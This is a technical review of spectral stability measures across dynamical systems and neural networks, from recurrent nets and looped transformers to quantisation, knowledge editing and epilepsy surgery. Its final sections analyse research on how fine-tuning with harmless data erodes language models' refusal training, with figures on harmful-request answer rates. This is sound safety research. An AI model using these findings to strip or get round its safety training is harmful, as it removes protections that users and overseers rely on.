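In the alternating example, the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A positive exponent means that nearby states separate exponentially, which is the usual sign of chaos, and a negative one means that they converge. The boundary between the two is therefore 0 instead of 1. Stopping at a chosen $t$ gives a finite-time exponent, which depends on $t$ and on the starting state. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) use finite-time exponents in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* for networks that process an input over a fixed stretch of time.

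Eigenvalues are enough to find the exponent in two special cases. At a fixed point the Jacobian never changes, so the exponent is the logarithm of its spectral radius. On a cycle, the relevant eigenvalues are those of the product of the Jacobians around the cycle.

A spectral radius above 1 at one state means only that the system will leave that state. A test case in *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity* (Wang, Chen and Thuerey, 2026) is a model of the flow behind a cylinder, which has both a fixed point and a cycle. At the fixed point, the largest eigenvalues have an absolute value of 1.005 per step, which would compound to a factor of about 150 over 1,000 steps. The flow instead settles into a steady oscillation, where the eigenvalues for one full cycle are 1, 0.28 and 0. The eigenvalue of 1 belongs to a shift along the cycle, which neither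 grows nor fades, and other disturbances die out.

### Recurrent and reservoir networks

A simple recurrent network updates its state $h$ from its previous state and an input $x$:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(W h_t + x_t)$$

A reservoir network has the same form, but its recurrent weights $W$ stay at their random starting values and only an output layer learns. For this to work, the network's state must depend on recent inputs and not on its initial state. A common rule of thumb is to scale $W$ until its spectral radius is below 1.

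The rule fails in both directions, because the Jacobian is $DW$ and not $W$. The diagonal matrix $D$ holds the slopes of the tanh function, which lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the input. One neuron with a weight of 2 shows one kind of failure, and two neurons with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

show the other.

| Network | Spectral radius of $W$ | Constant input | Result |
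|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 2 | 0 | Settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the start |
| One neuron | 2 | 3 | Reaches the same state from every start |
| Two neurons | 0 | 0 and 0 | Reaches zero within two steps |
| Two neurons | 0 | 2 and 10 | First neuron settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the start |

In the second row, the input pushes the neuron to where tanh is nearly flat, and the small slope offsets the large weight. In the last row, the input holds the second neuron near 1. That neuron had been cancelling the first neuron's feedback, and once it stops responding, the first neuron behaves like the single neuron in the top row. A spectral radius below 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable response to input.

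A spectral norm below 1 is sufficient, since tanh never has a slope above 1, but the condition is strict, and the two-neuron matrix fails it with a norm of 4. The Lyapunov exponent under realistic input is a better measure, but it can miss a lasting dependence on the starting state. In the last row it is about −1.8 at either resting state because nearby states converge, yet which resting state the network reaches still depends on which side it started on. A simple check is to run the network from several starting states with the same input.

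Strong convergence can also make a network harder to train, because the products of Jacobians that carry disturbances forward also carry training gradients backward. Kuehn and Wöhrer describe earlier work that adjusted recurrent networks' Lyapunov exponents during training to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding, and another study that linked good performance to exponents near 0. A network that must retain information about its inputs for a long time has to run close to its stability limit.

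### Memories that are all stable or all unstable

Attractor networks, a standard model of biological memory, make use of the way a system's final state can depend on its starting state. Each memory is a fixed point, and a network that starts from a partial cue should settle into the nearest one. This works only if the fixed points are stable.

Cohen and Lengyel (2025), in *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks*, chose the smallest weights that made $P$ patterns fixed points of a network with $N$ neurons. When every neuron is at least slightly active in every pattern, such weights exist up to a load $P/N$ of 1, but the fixed points became unstable at a lower critical load. Nearly all the patterns were stable below this load and unstable above it, so storing a few more could destabilize the rest. The load divided by the critical load is a spectral stress.

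They predicted the critical load by using random matrix theory to find the right-hand edge of the bulk of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. Because the model runs in continuous time, this edge must stay left of zero for the network to be stable. The bulk often predicted stability well, but in some networks an outlier eigenvalue crossed zero first. They identified two such outliers, one for a uniform shift in the activity of all neurons and one for a change in the strength of the whole pattern.

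The second can be seen in a simplified case where a neuron's firing rate is its input raised to the power $n$. If every rate rises by 1%, every input rises by 1%, and the new rates rise by about $n$%. For $n = 2$, the increase grows to about 2%, then about 4%, and so on. The eigenvalue for this direction is $n - 1$, so the memory is unstable for any $n$ above 1, whatever the bulk looks like. In simulations, changing a pattern's strength caused instability only when $n$ was above 1.

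The corrected theory still missed some cases. The estimate for the pattern-strength outlier assumes that the pattern is nearly an eigenvector of the Jacobian. Cohen and Lengyel applied it only where a correlation exceeded 0.95, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and their networks had at most 512 neurons. Anyone monitoring a larger system would do better to compute the leading eigenvalues directly than to infer them from the bulk.

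### Learned simulators of weather and fluids

Neural networks can imitate weather and ocean models in a fraction of the computing time, but some drift or blow up in long runs. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the Jacobian of a single step could predict these failures. The researchers trained 29 simulators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of chaotic flow that is much simpler than real weather.

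Two of the simulators predicted the next state directly. The other 27 predicted a rate of change, which a standard numerical integrator then turned into a step. For most of these, the Jacobian has the form

$$J = I + \Delta t\,K,$$

where $K$ comes from the learned rate of change. With a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.001, the eigenvalues stay close to 1 unless $K$ is very large. Nothing holds the eigenvalues of a direct simulator in place.

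Ainslie and colleagues compared models with different time steps by converting each model's largest eigenvalue to a growth rate per unit of time, $\ln|\lambda_{\max}|/\Delta t$. The last column below applies the error formula from the start of this section, treating the factor as constant.

| Simulator | Growth rate | Factor per step of 0.001 | Error after 100 steps, relative to one step |
|---|---|---|---|
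| Integrated, highest rate | 0.34 | 1.0003 | 102 |
| Direct, lower rate | 48.1 | 1.049 | 2,470 |
| Direct, higher rate | 60.2 | 1.062 | 6,620 |

In actual runs, both direct simulators' forecasts became unphysical within a few steps. Their errors levelled off after tens to hundreds of steps, by which time the forecasts were as far from the truth as an unrelated state would be. The integrated simulators' errors grew slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

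A simulator should amplify small disturbances no faster than the system it imitates. The real system here is chaotic and amplifies them itself, with a Lyapunov exponent of the order of 0.1. The linear part of the equation alone gives a growth factor of 1.00025 per step, and two of the integrated simulators had factors of 1.00018 and 1.00020. A simulator whose disturbances all died out would also be wrong, because it would not reproduce the chaos.

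The largest eigenvalue clearly separates the two designs, but it is less useful for choosing among the integrated simulators. As Ainslie and colleagues point out, the integrator would put the eigenvalues near 1 even if the network had learned the wrong dynamics. One integrated simulator made larger errors at each step, and within about 10,000 steps it was as far from the correct state as an unrelated state would be. Two others had the same largest eigenvalue, 1.0002, but differed visibly in accuracy.

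Their formula predicted the error after ten steps across the explicitly integrated simulators. However, a factor of 1.0002 multiplies the one-step error by 10.009 over ten steps, and a factor of exactly 1 would multiply it by 10, so this result barely tests the eigenvalue. There were also only two direct simulators, too few to give much evidence of how well the formula would rank models of that kind.

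They then added a training penalty on how much the Jacobian amplifies the current error. Judging by the fitted growth curves, this reduced error growth over 100 steps by 8% to 17%, depending on the integrator. The penalty doesn't necessarily lower the largest eigenvalue, since the error may not point along the corresponding eigenvector.

Wang and colleagues use the same Jacobian to learn whether the physical system itself is stable. They averaged the Jacobians of five trained networks and compared the result with known equations. For a nonlinear wave equation, the average gave the leading unstable eigenvalue accurately, but the weaker modes were noisy. A purely linear fit to the same data wrongly gave more than one unstable mode. So an eigenvalue above 1 in a learned simulator may correctly describe the flow, and it is a warning only if it exceeds the true value.

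If the real system is known to be stable, one can clip the model's eigenvalues so that none exceeds 1 in absolute value. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Spectral Clipping*, Guo, Han and Ravichandar (2024) did this to linear models fitted to video and robot data by least squares, leaving the eigenvectors unchanged. On traffic videos compressed to 30 dimensions, the errors of the unclipped models grew significantly over time. Clipping stopped this growth and matched the accuracy of slower methods that enforce stability during fitting. Because clipping keeps the eigenvectors, it doesn't prevent temporary growth. Clipping would also be a mistake for a chaotic system, where some growth is real.

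### State-space models with stability built in

State-space models process long sequences by updating a hidden state with a linear map, so nothing like tanh limits the state if an eigenvalue exceeds 1. Their designers therefore often choose a formula for the weights that rules this out. In *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models* (Boyer, Rusch and Rus, 2025), each pair of state variables acts as a damped oscillator with stiffness $A$, damping $G$ and time step $\Delta t$. As long as $(G - \Delta t A)^2 \le 4A$, both eigenvalues have absolute value

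$$|\lambda| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \Delta t\,G}}.$$

This can't exceed 1 if the damping is not negative. The model enforces both conditions throughout training by setting any negative $G$ to zero and keeping $A$ within the allowed range. With $\Delta t = 1$ and $G = 0.04$, the state keeps 14% of a signal after 100 steps, and with $G = 0$ it keeps all of it.

Building stability in too rigidly can hurt accuracy. Two earlier versions of the model were also stable but tied the damping to the frequency of oscillation. Boyer and colleagues trained all three to imitate a system with a single eigenvalue of 0.8, which neither older version could represent. The older versions' errors were 10 and 31 times as large as the new version's.

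### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. Training often fails because the activations explode. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one pass through the loop as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $e$ is the encoded input, which the model adds again at every pass, and $R$ contains the attention and feed-forward layers. If one ignores $R$, the state stays bounded as long as the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1. Some earlier designs fixed it at exactly 1, and others let training choose any $A$.

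Parcae makes $A$ diagonal, with entries of the form $\exp(-\Delta e^{a})$, where $\Delta$ is a positive step size. Each entry lies between 0 and 1 for any learned value of $a$, so $A$ can't cause lasting growth. A diagonal matrix is also normal, so $A$ can't cause temporary growth either. The team trained three designs at five step sizes.

| Training step size | Unconstrained loop | With extra normalisation | Parcae |
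|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Converged | Converged | Converged |
| 0.0004 | Diverged | Converged | Converged |
| 0.0006 | Diverged | Diverged | Converged |
| 0.0008 | Diverged | Diverged | Converged |
| 0.001 | Diverged | Diverged | Converged |

In the unconstrained design, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while the runs that converged had kept it below 1. This could mean that divergence raised the radius. Stronger evidence that a large radius causes divergence comes from a 140-million-parameter looped model, which diverged without the constraint on $A$ but finished training with it.

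The constraint left two problems that the spectral radius of $A$ doesn't reveal. First, the model reached a loss of 2.97 with eight passes but 8.99 with only one. Mixing different numbers of passes within each training batch lowered the single-pass loss to 3.38. Second, loss spikes appeared late in large runs, after about 170,000 steps, until Prairie and colleagues normalised the encoded input.

Models can also learn a stable $A$ on their own. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports spectral radii of 0.24 to 0.52 in four trained models. At a radius of 0.52, the linear part keeps about 0.5% of the initial state after eight passes.

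Forgetting the initial state is harmless only if the loop receives the input again at every pass. The loop $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t$ goes to zero from any start, while $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + e$, where $e$ is the input, settles at $2e$ and still depends on the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves more generally that, without repeated input, a loop whose Jacobian has a spectral radius below 1 at its fixed point gradually loses the information it started with.

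A system can also appear to converge when it hasn't. In the mechanistic study, the states of untrained models without repeated input grew without limit. Each pass added too little relative to their size to change their direction much, so successive states pointed in almost the same direction and the models appeared to settle. Tracking the length of the state as well as its direction would reveal the growth.

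All of this concerns $A$, but the layers in $R$ can amplify a disturbance too. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) found exploding activations even in models with normalisation in every layer. A more complete check uses the Jacobian of the whole pass, $\partial h_{t+1}/\partial h_t$. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) penalises its spectral radius during training, at randomly chosen numbers of passes so that the penalty covers more of the path. The penalty encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it. Some designs do come with a proof, but according to *Looped Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, one such proof assumes that each pass brings states closer together, which may not hold in practice.

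### Depth as time

An ordinary deep network can be treated in the same way, with its layers in place of time steps. In a residual network each layer adds a correction to its input, $x_k = x_{k-1} + f_k(x_{k-1})$, which is also how a simple numerical integrator advances a differential equation. A neural ODE takes this literally and lets the input flow along a learned differential equation for a time $T$. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent over the whole flow is then

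$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\|J\|_2,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the input. This is the spectral norm used to bound sensitivity to changed inputs, on a logarithmic scale. An exponent of 0.3 with $T = 10$ means that the flow can stretch a small change twentyfold.

The exponent is useful because one can compute it for part of the flow and see where the stretching happens. Kuehn and Wöhrer did this for two small neural ODEs that separated two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Inputs with high exponents formed a ridge that closely followed the boundary between the classes. In the first network, the largest exponents appeared early in the flow.

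They then penalised high exponents during training. Penalising the whole flow lowered the exponents but left the boundary almost unchanged, because the final linear layer rescaled its weights to compensate. Lower exponents are therefore poor evidence of robustness unless the calculation includes that layer. Penalising only the early part of the flow, up to $T = 2$ in one network and $T = 6$ in the other, widened the band of low-confidence answers around the boundary, so fewer inputs near it would get a confident wrong answer. It also took less computation.

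Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that this improves robustness to adversarial attacks. Their evidence is a set of plots for two-dimensional toy data. A stronger test would measure how large an attack each network withstands, preferably on images.

### Neural fragility in epilepsy

Epilepsy is one of the few cases in which researchers have compared a spectral measure of fragility with real failures. When drugs don't control a person's seizures, surgeons may try to remove the region of the brain where they start. Success rates vary between 30% and 70%, partly because that region is hard to locate. *Neural fragility as an EEG marker of the seizure onset zone* (Li et al., 2021) proposed looking for the places where a small change would destabilise the whole network.

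*High-performance prediction of epilepsy surgical outcomes based on the genetic neural networks*, a later study that uses the measure, sets out the calculation:

1. Take a quarter of a second of recordings from electrodes inside the skull and fit a linear model, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$, with one entry of $x$ per electrode.
2. For each electrode, find the smallest change to its column of $A$ that makes the network unstable. The column holds that electrode's influence on all the others.
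3. Count an electrode as more fragile the smaller this change is.

Suppose the non-normal matrix from the first section, with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), described two electrodes. A change of 0.002 in the first column can bring the matrix to the limit, while the second column would need a change of 0.1, so the first electrode is fifty times as fragile as the second. This measure identifies the weak point, and it is closer to the definition of fragility than a stress is because it gives the distance to the limit in units of the disturbance.

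Li and colleagues tested whether fragility predicted surgical outcomes, using past recordings from 91 patients, of whom 44 had successful surgery and 47 did not. They expected surgery to succeed if the region that clinicians had marked as the source was the fragile one, so a classifier compared fragility inside and outside that region. The classifier identified 43 of the 47 failures and had an overall accuracy of 76%. Fragility also predicted outcomes better than 20 other measures taken from the same recordings.

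The paper compares the 76% with an accuracy of 48% for clinicians, but the 48% is the share of operations that succeeded. Predicting failure for every operation would have been 52% accurate. The classifier is also much better at predicting failures than successes. Its overall accuracy implies that it was right about only some 26 of the 44 successful operations and wrongly predicted failure for the other 18 or so.

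Later results are consistent with this. *Neural Fragility of the Intracranial EEG Network Decreases after Surgical Resection* (Li, Myers and colleagues, 2021) reported that fragility fell after surgeons removed the suspected tissue. *Interictal neural fragility predicts seizure onset zone and surgical outcomes* used recordings made between seizures and found higher fragility in the onset region of patients whose surgery succeeded. If this finding is confirmed, patients might not need to wait in hospital for several seizures. Three researchers on the original study, including its lead author, own shares in a company that analyses epilepsy data, which makes replication by unconnected teams more valuable.

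The 2021 test was retrospective, and the surgeons had chosen what to remove without knowing the fragility scores. A trial in which the scores help guide surgery would be needed to test whether operating on the most fragile region cures more patients.

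## Changing weights after training: fine-tuning, editing and compression

Developers often change a network's weights after its main training by fine-tuning it on new data, overwriting single facts, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Any of these changes can damage abilities the developers didn't mean to change, and the curvature of the loss gives an estimate of how much.

### Stiff and soft directions

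Near a minimum, a small weight change $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Changes of equal length can therefore raise the loss by very different amounts. If a network has two weights and $H = \mathrm{diag}(100, 0.01)$, a small change to the first weight raises the loss about 10,000 times as much as an equal change to the second.

| Change of length 0.1 | Calculation | Rise in loss |
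|---|---|---|
| Along the first weight (stiff) | $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2$ | 0.5 |
| Along the second weight (soft) | $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 0.1^2$ | 0.00005 |

If the largest tolerable rise is 0.1, the limit on the curvature is $2 \times 0.1/0.1^2 = 20$. The stress is then 5 in the stiff direction and 0.0005 in the soft one.

In a large network, a random change to the weights lies mostly outside the stiff directions. A random change of length $r$ to $n$ weights raises the loss by $r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2n$ on average. If a network has a million weights, ten with a curvature of 100 and the rest with none, a random change of length 0.1 raises the loss by an average of 0.000005, while a change of the same length along one of the ten raises it by 0.5.

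The Hessian has to be computed on the task one wants to protect. The weights also have to be near a minimum for that task, because otherwise the slope of the loss adds a first-order term. Rescaling a network's weights changes its curvature, so the estimate is better for comparing directions of weight change within one network than for comparing different networks.

Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, tested this on small image classifiers. They used $J^\top J$ in place of the Hessian, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. They then changed the weights by a vector of length 1, at random or along directions with large eigenvalues.

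| Network | Accuracy before | After random changes | After a change along stiff directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 88–91% | 13% |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST digits | 98% | 97.2–97.6% | 70% |

Guessing would score 10% in both cases, so the aimed change reduced the larger network's accuracy to close to chance. By the paper's threshold, fewer than one in 10,000 directions in VGG-11 were stiff.

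Raghavan and colleagues also deleted nodes, which is a much larger change. VGG-11 still worked after losing about 60% of the nodes in any layer, but failed abruptly beyond that. The matrix $J^\top J$ changes as the damage grows, so a spectrum measured on the intact network can't show where it will fail. They had to recompute the matrix as they deleted nodes, and found that it changed fastest around the point of failure.

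Sensitivity may also depend on how long a model was pre-trained. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pre-training makes language models more sensitive to later weight changes. Eventually, this added sensitivity makes a model forget more than it gained from the extra pre-training. Smaller changes reduce the forgetting but also limit what the model can learn.

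### Choosing precision in quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and its rounding errors are close to random. If the permitted values are a distance $s$ apart, the errors are roughly uniform between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, with a mean square of $s^2/12$. When they are also independent, the cross terms in $d^\top H d$ average to zero, and the expected rise in the loss is

$$\frac{s^2}{24}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

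Removing one bit doubles $s$ and so quadruples the damage. It is therefore better to give more bits to the layers with larger traces. For example, layers A and B might be the same size, each with weights that span a range of width 1, but have traces of 1,000 and 10 respectively.

| Bits for A | Bits for B | Rise from A | Rise from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.164 |
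| 5 | 3 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.104 | 0.107 |

All four rows use the same amount of memory, but the best split causes less than a quarter as much damage as the equal split. At one or two bits the errors are no longer small, so the ranking of the rows is more reliable than the predicted amounts of damage. HAWQ-V2, a method from 2019, ranks layers in this way by their average Hessian trace, which it estimates with Hutchinson's method.

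GPTQ, a 2022 method for large language models, is designed to make the rounding errors depend on one another. It rounds the weights in order and adjusts those not yet rounded to cancel part of the error so far. It uses the curvature of the squared error in a single layer's output. This curvature depends only on the layer's inputs and is easy to compute, but it ignores interactions between layers, which mattered a good deal in the two language models that Granziol and Juarev tested.

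### Repeated editing and the largest singular values

Knowledge editing overwrites particular facts by changing weights directly. One edit usually does little harm, but thousands can ruin a model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace this damage to the directions with the largest singular values in the feed-forward weight matrices of LLaMA3-8B.

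They first sorted each matrix's singular directions into ten groups, so that each group's singular values added up to a tenth of the total. They then added random noise of a fixed total size to one group at a time. Noise in the top two groups sharply reduced scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while noise in the bottom three groups had little or no effect.

They then made 2,000 edits with an editor called MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Both the success of the edits and the model's general abilities held steady at first, deteriorated rapidly after round 10, and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. By then, the leading singular vectors were nearly at right angles to the originals. But the similarity between the old and new dominant subspaces dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing, so although this measure describes the collapse well,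 it would have given poor warning of it.

Better evidence that the disturbance causes the harm comes from their remedy, REVIVE. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the output and input singular vectors of the original matrix. REVIVE writes each edit as

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$$

and sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero whenever $i$ or $j$ is among the top $k$ directions. Over 10,000 edits, plain MEMIT degraded rapidly on a question-answering benchmark called ZsRE. With REVIVE, it still had an efficacy score of 83.45% on LLaMA3. The filter also makes every edit smaller, which could account for some of the benefit. A filter that removed equally large components at random would separate the two effects.

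### What the smallest singular values hold

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that small singular values can matter as well as large ones. They compared the weight matrices of three language models with the Marchenko–Pastur law for pure noise, and some of the matrices departed from it at both the bottom and the top of the spectrum. At both ends, the singular vectors tended to line up with principal directions of the layer's activations.

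They next split the singular values of each matrix into ten equal-sized groups by rank and set one group to zero. In the feed-forward matrices of Pythia, a small language model, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing some of the middle groups.

Staats and colleagues also varied when they removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values. Removing them before fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions kept accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works largely through these small values. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because fine-tuning can repair damage only if the values are removed first. Comparing the effects of removing different groups of values after fine-tuning avoids this problem, and the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that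 the smallest tenth can be the third most influential group in that comparison.

These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues', because adding noise and removing a component test different things. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by $W$, and the input has mean square $c$ along a singular direction with singular value $\sigma$. Removing that direction changes the output by $\sigma^2 c$ in mean square, while adding noise of size $r$ in that direction changes it by $r^2c$, whatever $\sigma$ is.

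| Direction | $\sigma$ | $c$ | Effect of noise of size 1 | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Small | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Here the small direction matters more than the medium-sized one on both tests, because the inputs vary more along it. The editing experiment could easily miss a few such directions. The bottom tenth of the total singular value covers far more directions than the top tenth, so most of the noise spread across it falls on directions where it does no harm.

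The two experiments also tested different abilities. Zhang and colleagues measured general language skills, which seem to depend mainly on the large directions, while the BERT experiment measured losses on a task the model had just learned through fine-tuning. REVIVE uses this division by writing new facts only into the lower directions. If the edited part of the matrix has no singular value above the protected ones, later compressing the model by keeping only the top $k$ singular values deletes every edit.

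Truncating the spectrum of the fine-tuning update has a different effect from truncating the spectrum of the weights. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, kept only the largest singular values of the difference, and added the truncated difference back to the original weights. Across three models and four classification benchmarks, this made the models rely less on misleading shortcuts and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

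The two operations differ, for example, when fine-tuning changes $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(10.1, 1.5)$. Keeping only the top singular value of the fine-tuned weights leaves 10.1 and discards the change of 0.5, which is most of the update. If we truncate the update instead, we keep that change and lose only the change of 0.1.

### Does fine-tuning drift into the directions that hold safety?

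Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo this training, sometimes within 100 examples. This is surprising if safety depends on only a few stiff directions, since an unrelated change should mostly miss them.

Max Springer and colleagues propose an explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026). They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix $F$ for safe answers, so that a weight change $d$ costs about $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top F d$. Their argument rests on three conditions:

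1. A few eigenvectors of $F$ account for nearly all of its spectrum.
2. The fine-tuning gradient $g$ starts out almost perpendicular to these eigenvectors.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them.

If $H_{\text{ft}}$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, then after a short training time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -tg + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 H_{\text{ft}}\,g.$$

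The first term has no component in the sensitive directions, but the second term can have one. Let $P$ be the projection onto those directions and $\gamma = \|F^{1/2}P H_{\text{ft}}\,g\|$ the strength of the bend. The weighted movement into the sensitive directions is about $\gamma t^2/2$. The damage is about half the square of that movement, or $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

An example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x + 0.1xy$ and the safety loss be $50y^2$, with both weights starting at zero. The initial gradient points along $x$, which does not affect the safety loss. But as $x$ grows, the term $0.1xy$ creates a slope along $y$, which does.

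| Training time | $x$ | $y$ | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.013 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.050 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2.01 | −0.201 | 2.0 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden failure. A defence therefore has to keep correcting the path as training goes on, rather than just remove the sensitive part of the first gradient.

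The theory assumes that the model's safe behaviour starts out exactly right, that training takes infinitely small steps, and that little time has passed. If the initial overlap is $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, the guaranteed movement is only $\gamma t^2/2 - \varepsilon t$. This is positive only when $t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, and by then the short-time approximation may have failed.

The derivation of the fourth-power law also has a gap. The theorem on damage allows an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved. Since that distance grows in proportion to $t$, the error can grow as $t^3$, which exceeds $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The law needs a further condition to rule this out. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety an intrinsic property of gradient descent, but they describe a mechanism that operates only when its conditions hold.

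### Tests of the drift argument

For the first condition, Springer and colleagues compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions and computed $F$ from 100 safe answers. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, partly because a matrix built from 100 answers, with one gradient per answer, can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, $d^\top F d$, from the weight changes. Another language model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. LoRA, in the table, trains a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix.

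| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions picked by gradient | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
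| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the overlap score mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, but it failed for the instructions picked by gradient. Under LoRA, it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Computing the score requires the final weight change, and by then one could simply test the model, although the paper describes the score as a way to assess risk in advance.

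The experiments also don't test the central claim. Springer and colleagues didn't measure $\gamma$, because the calculation took too much compute, and the overlap score measures only where the weights ended up, so it can't establish that curvature bent their path. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama lost no safety, finishing with a score of 1.10, slightly better than the original model's.

### Flat, shared or merely overruled

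Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety depends on few directions, but dispute that safety training leaves them sharply curved. In Llama-3.1-8B, extra safety training cut the largest Fisher eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest eigenvalue of one matrix in the last layer 11.2-fold. The corresponding rise for a science task was 1.2-fold.

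Guo and colleagues' model, trained on about 10,000 refusals, went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering 59.6% of them. They say general ability suffered much less. That claim is weak for Llama, because the same 100 examples cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.1% to 47.2%, and guessing would give 25%. The contrast was clearer on Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about five points.

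The changes in curvature may result from the change in behaviour. Guo and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix from the gradients of given refusals. In a yes-or-no model that refuses with probability $p$, the squared gradient contains a factor of $(1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts this factor a hundredfold, and the factor grows as refusals become less likely. A model that refuses reliably will therefore look flat by this measure, and one that has stopped refusing will look sharp. Since they took the second measurement after the fine-tuning, it can't show that sharpening came first.

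They also chose 100 examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful training data. Safety still broke down, and under one selection method the model answered between 53% and 55% of harmful requests. Safety can therefore break down without an initial push towards harmful behaviour, which is consistent with the drift argument but does not confirm it.

Guo and colleagues think the model keeps its knowledge of what is harmful but loses the link from that knowledge to a refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the share of harmful requests answered from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. This is good evidence that much of what the model learned survives. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model also restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing.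 That result is less informative than it looks, because those activations almost entirely determine the next word, and copying activations at any point that close to the output would have much the same effect.

Methods that limit curvature or restrict updates helped at first, but models answered more harmful requests as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models answered 11.0% of harmful requests with LoRA and 42.1% with ASAM, which steers training towards flat regions. With 5,000 examples, the figures were 31.2% and 49.4%.

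A different objection is that the directions that matter for safety also matter for other behavior. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They took the leading singular directions of the weight change produced by safety training, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the fine-tuning update along those directions preserved more of its effect, on both mathematical skill and harmfulness, than keeping an equally large random part.

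Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the same directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill, and was no more selective than removing random directions. They infer that defences based on protecting a safety subspace will reduce usefulness about as much as they improve safety.

This doesn't refute the drift argument, because the directions in which safety training moved the weights furthest need not have the highest curvature. A few high-curvature directions could also matter for both safety and mathematics. But it undermines the hope that one could easily find and protect these directions.

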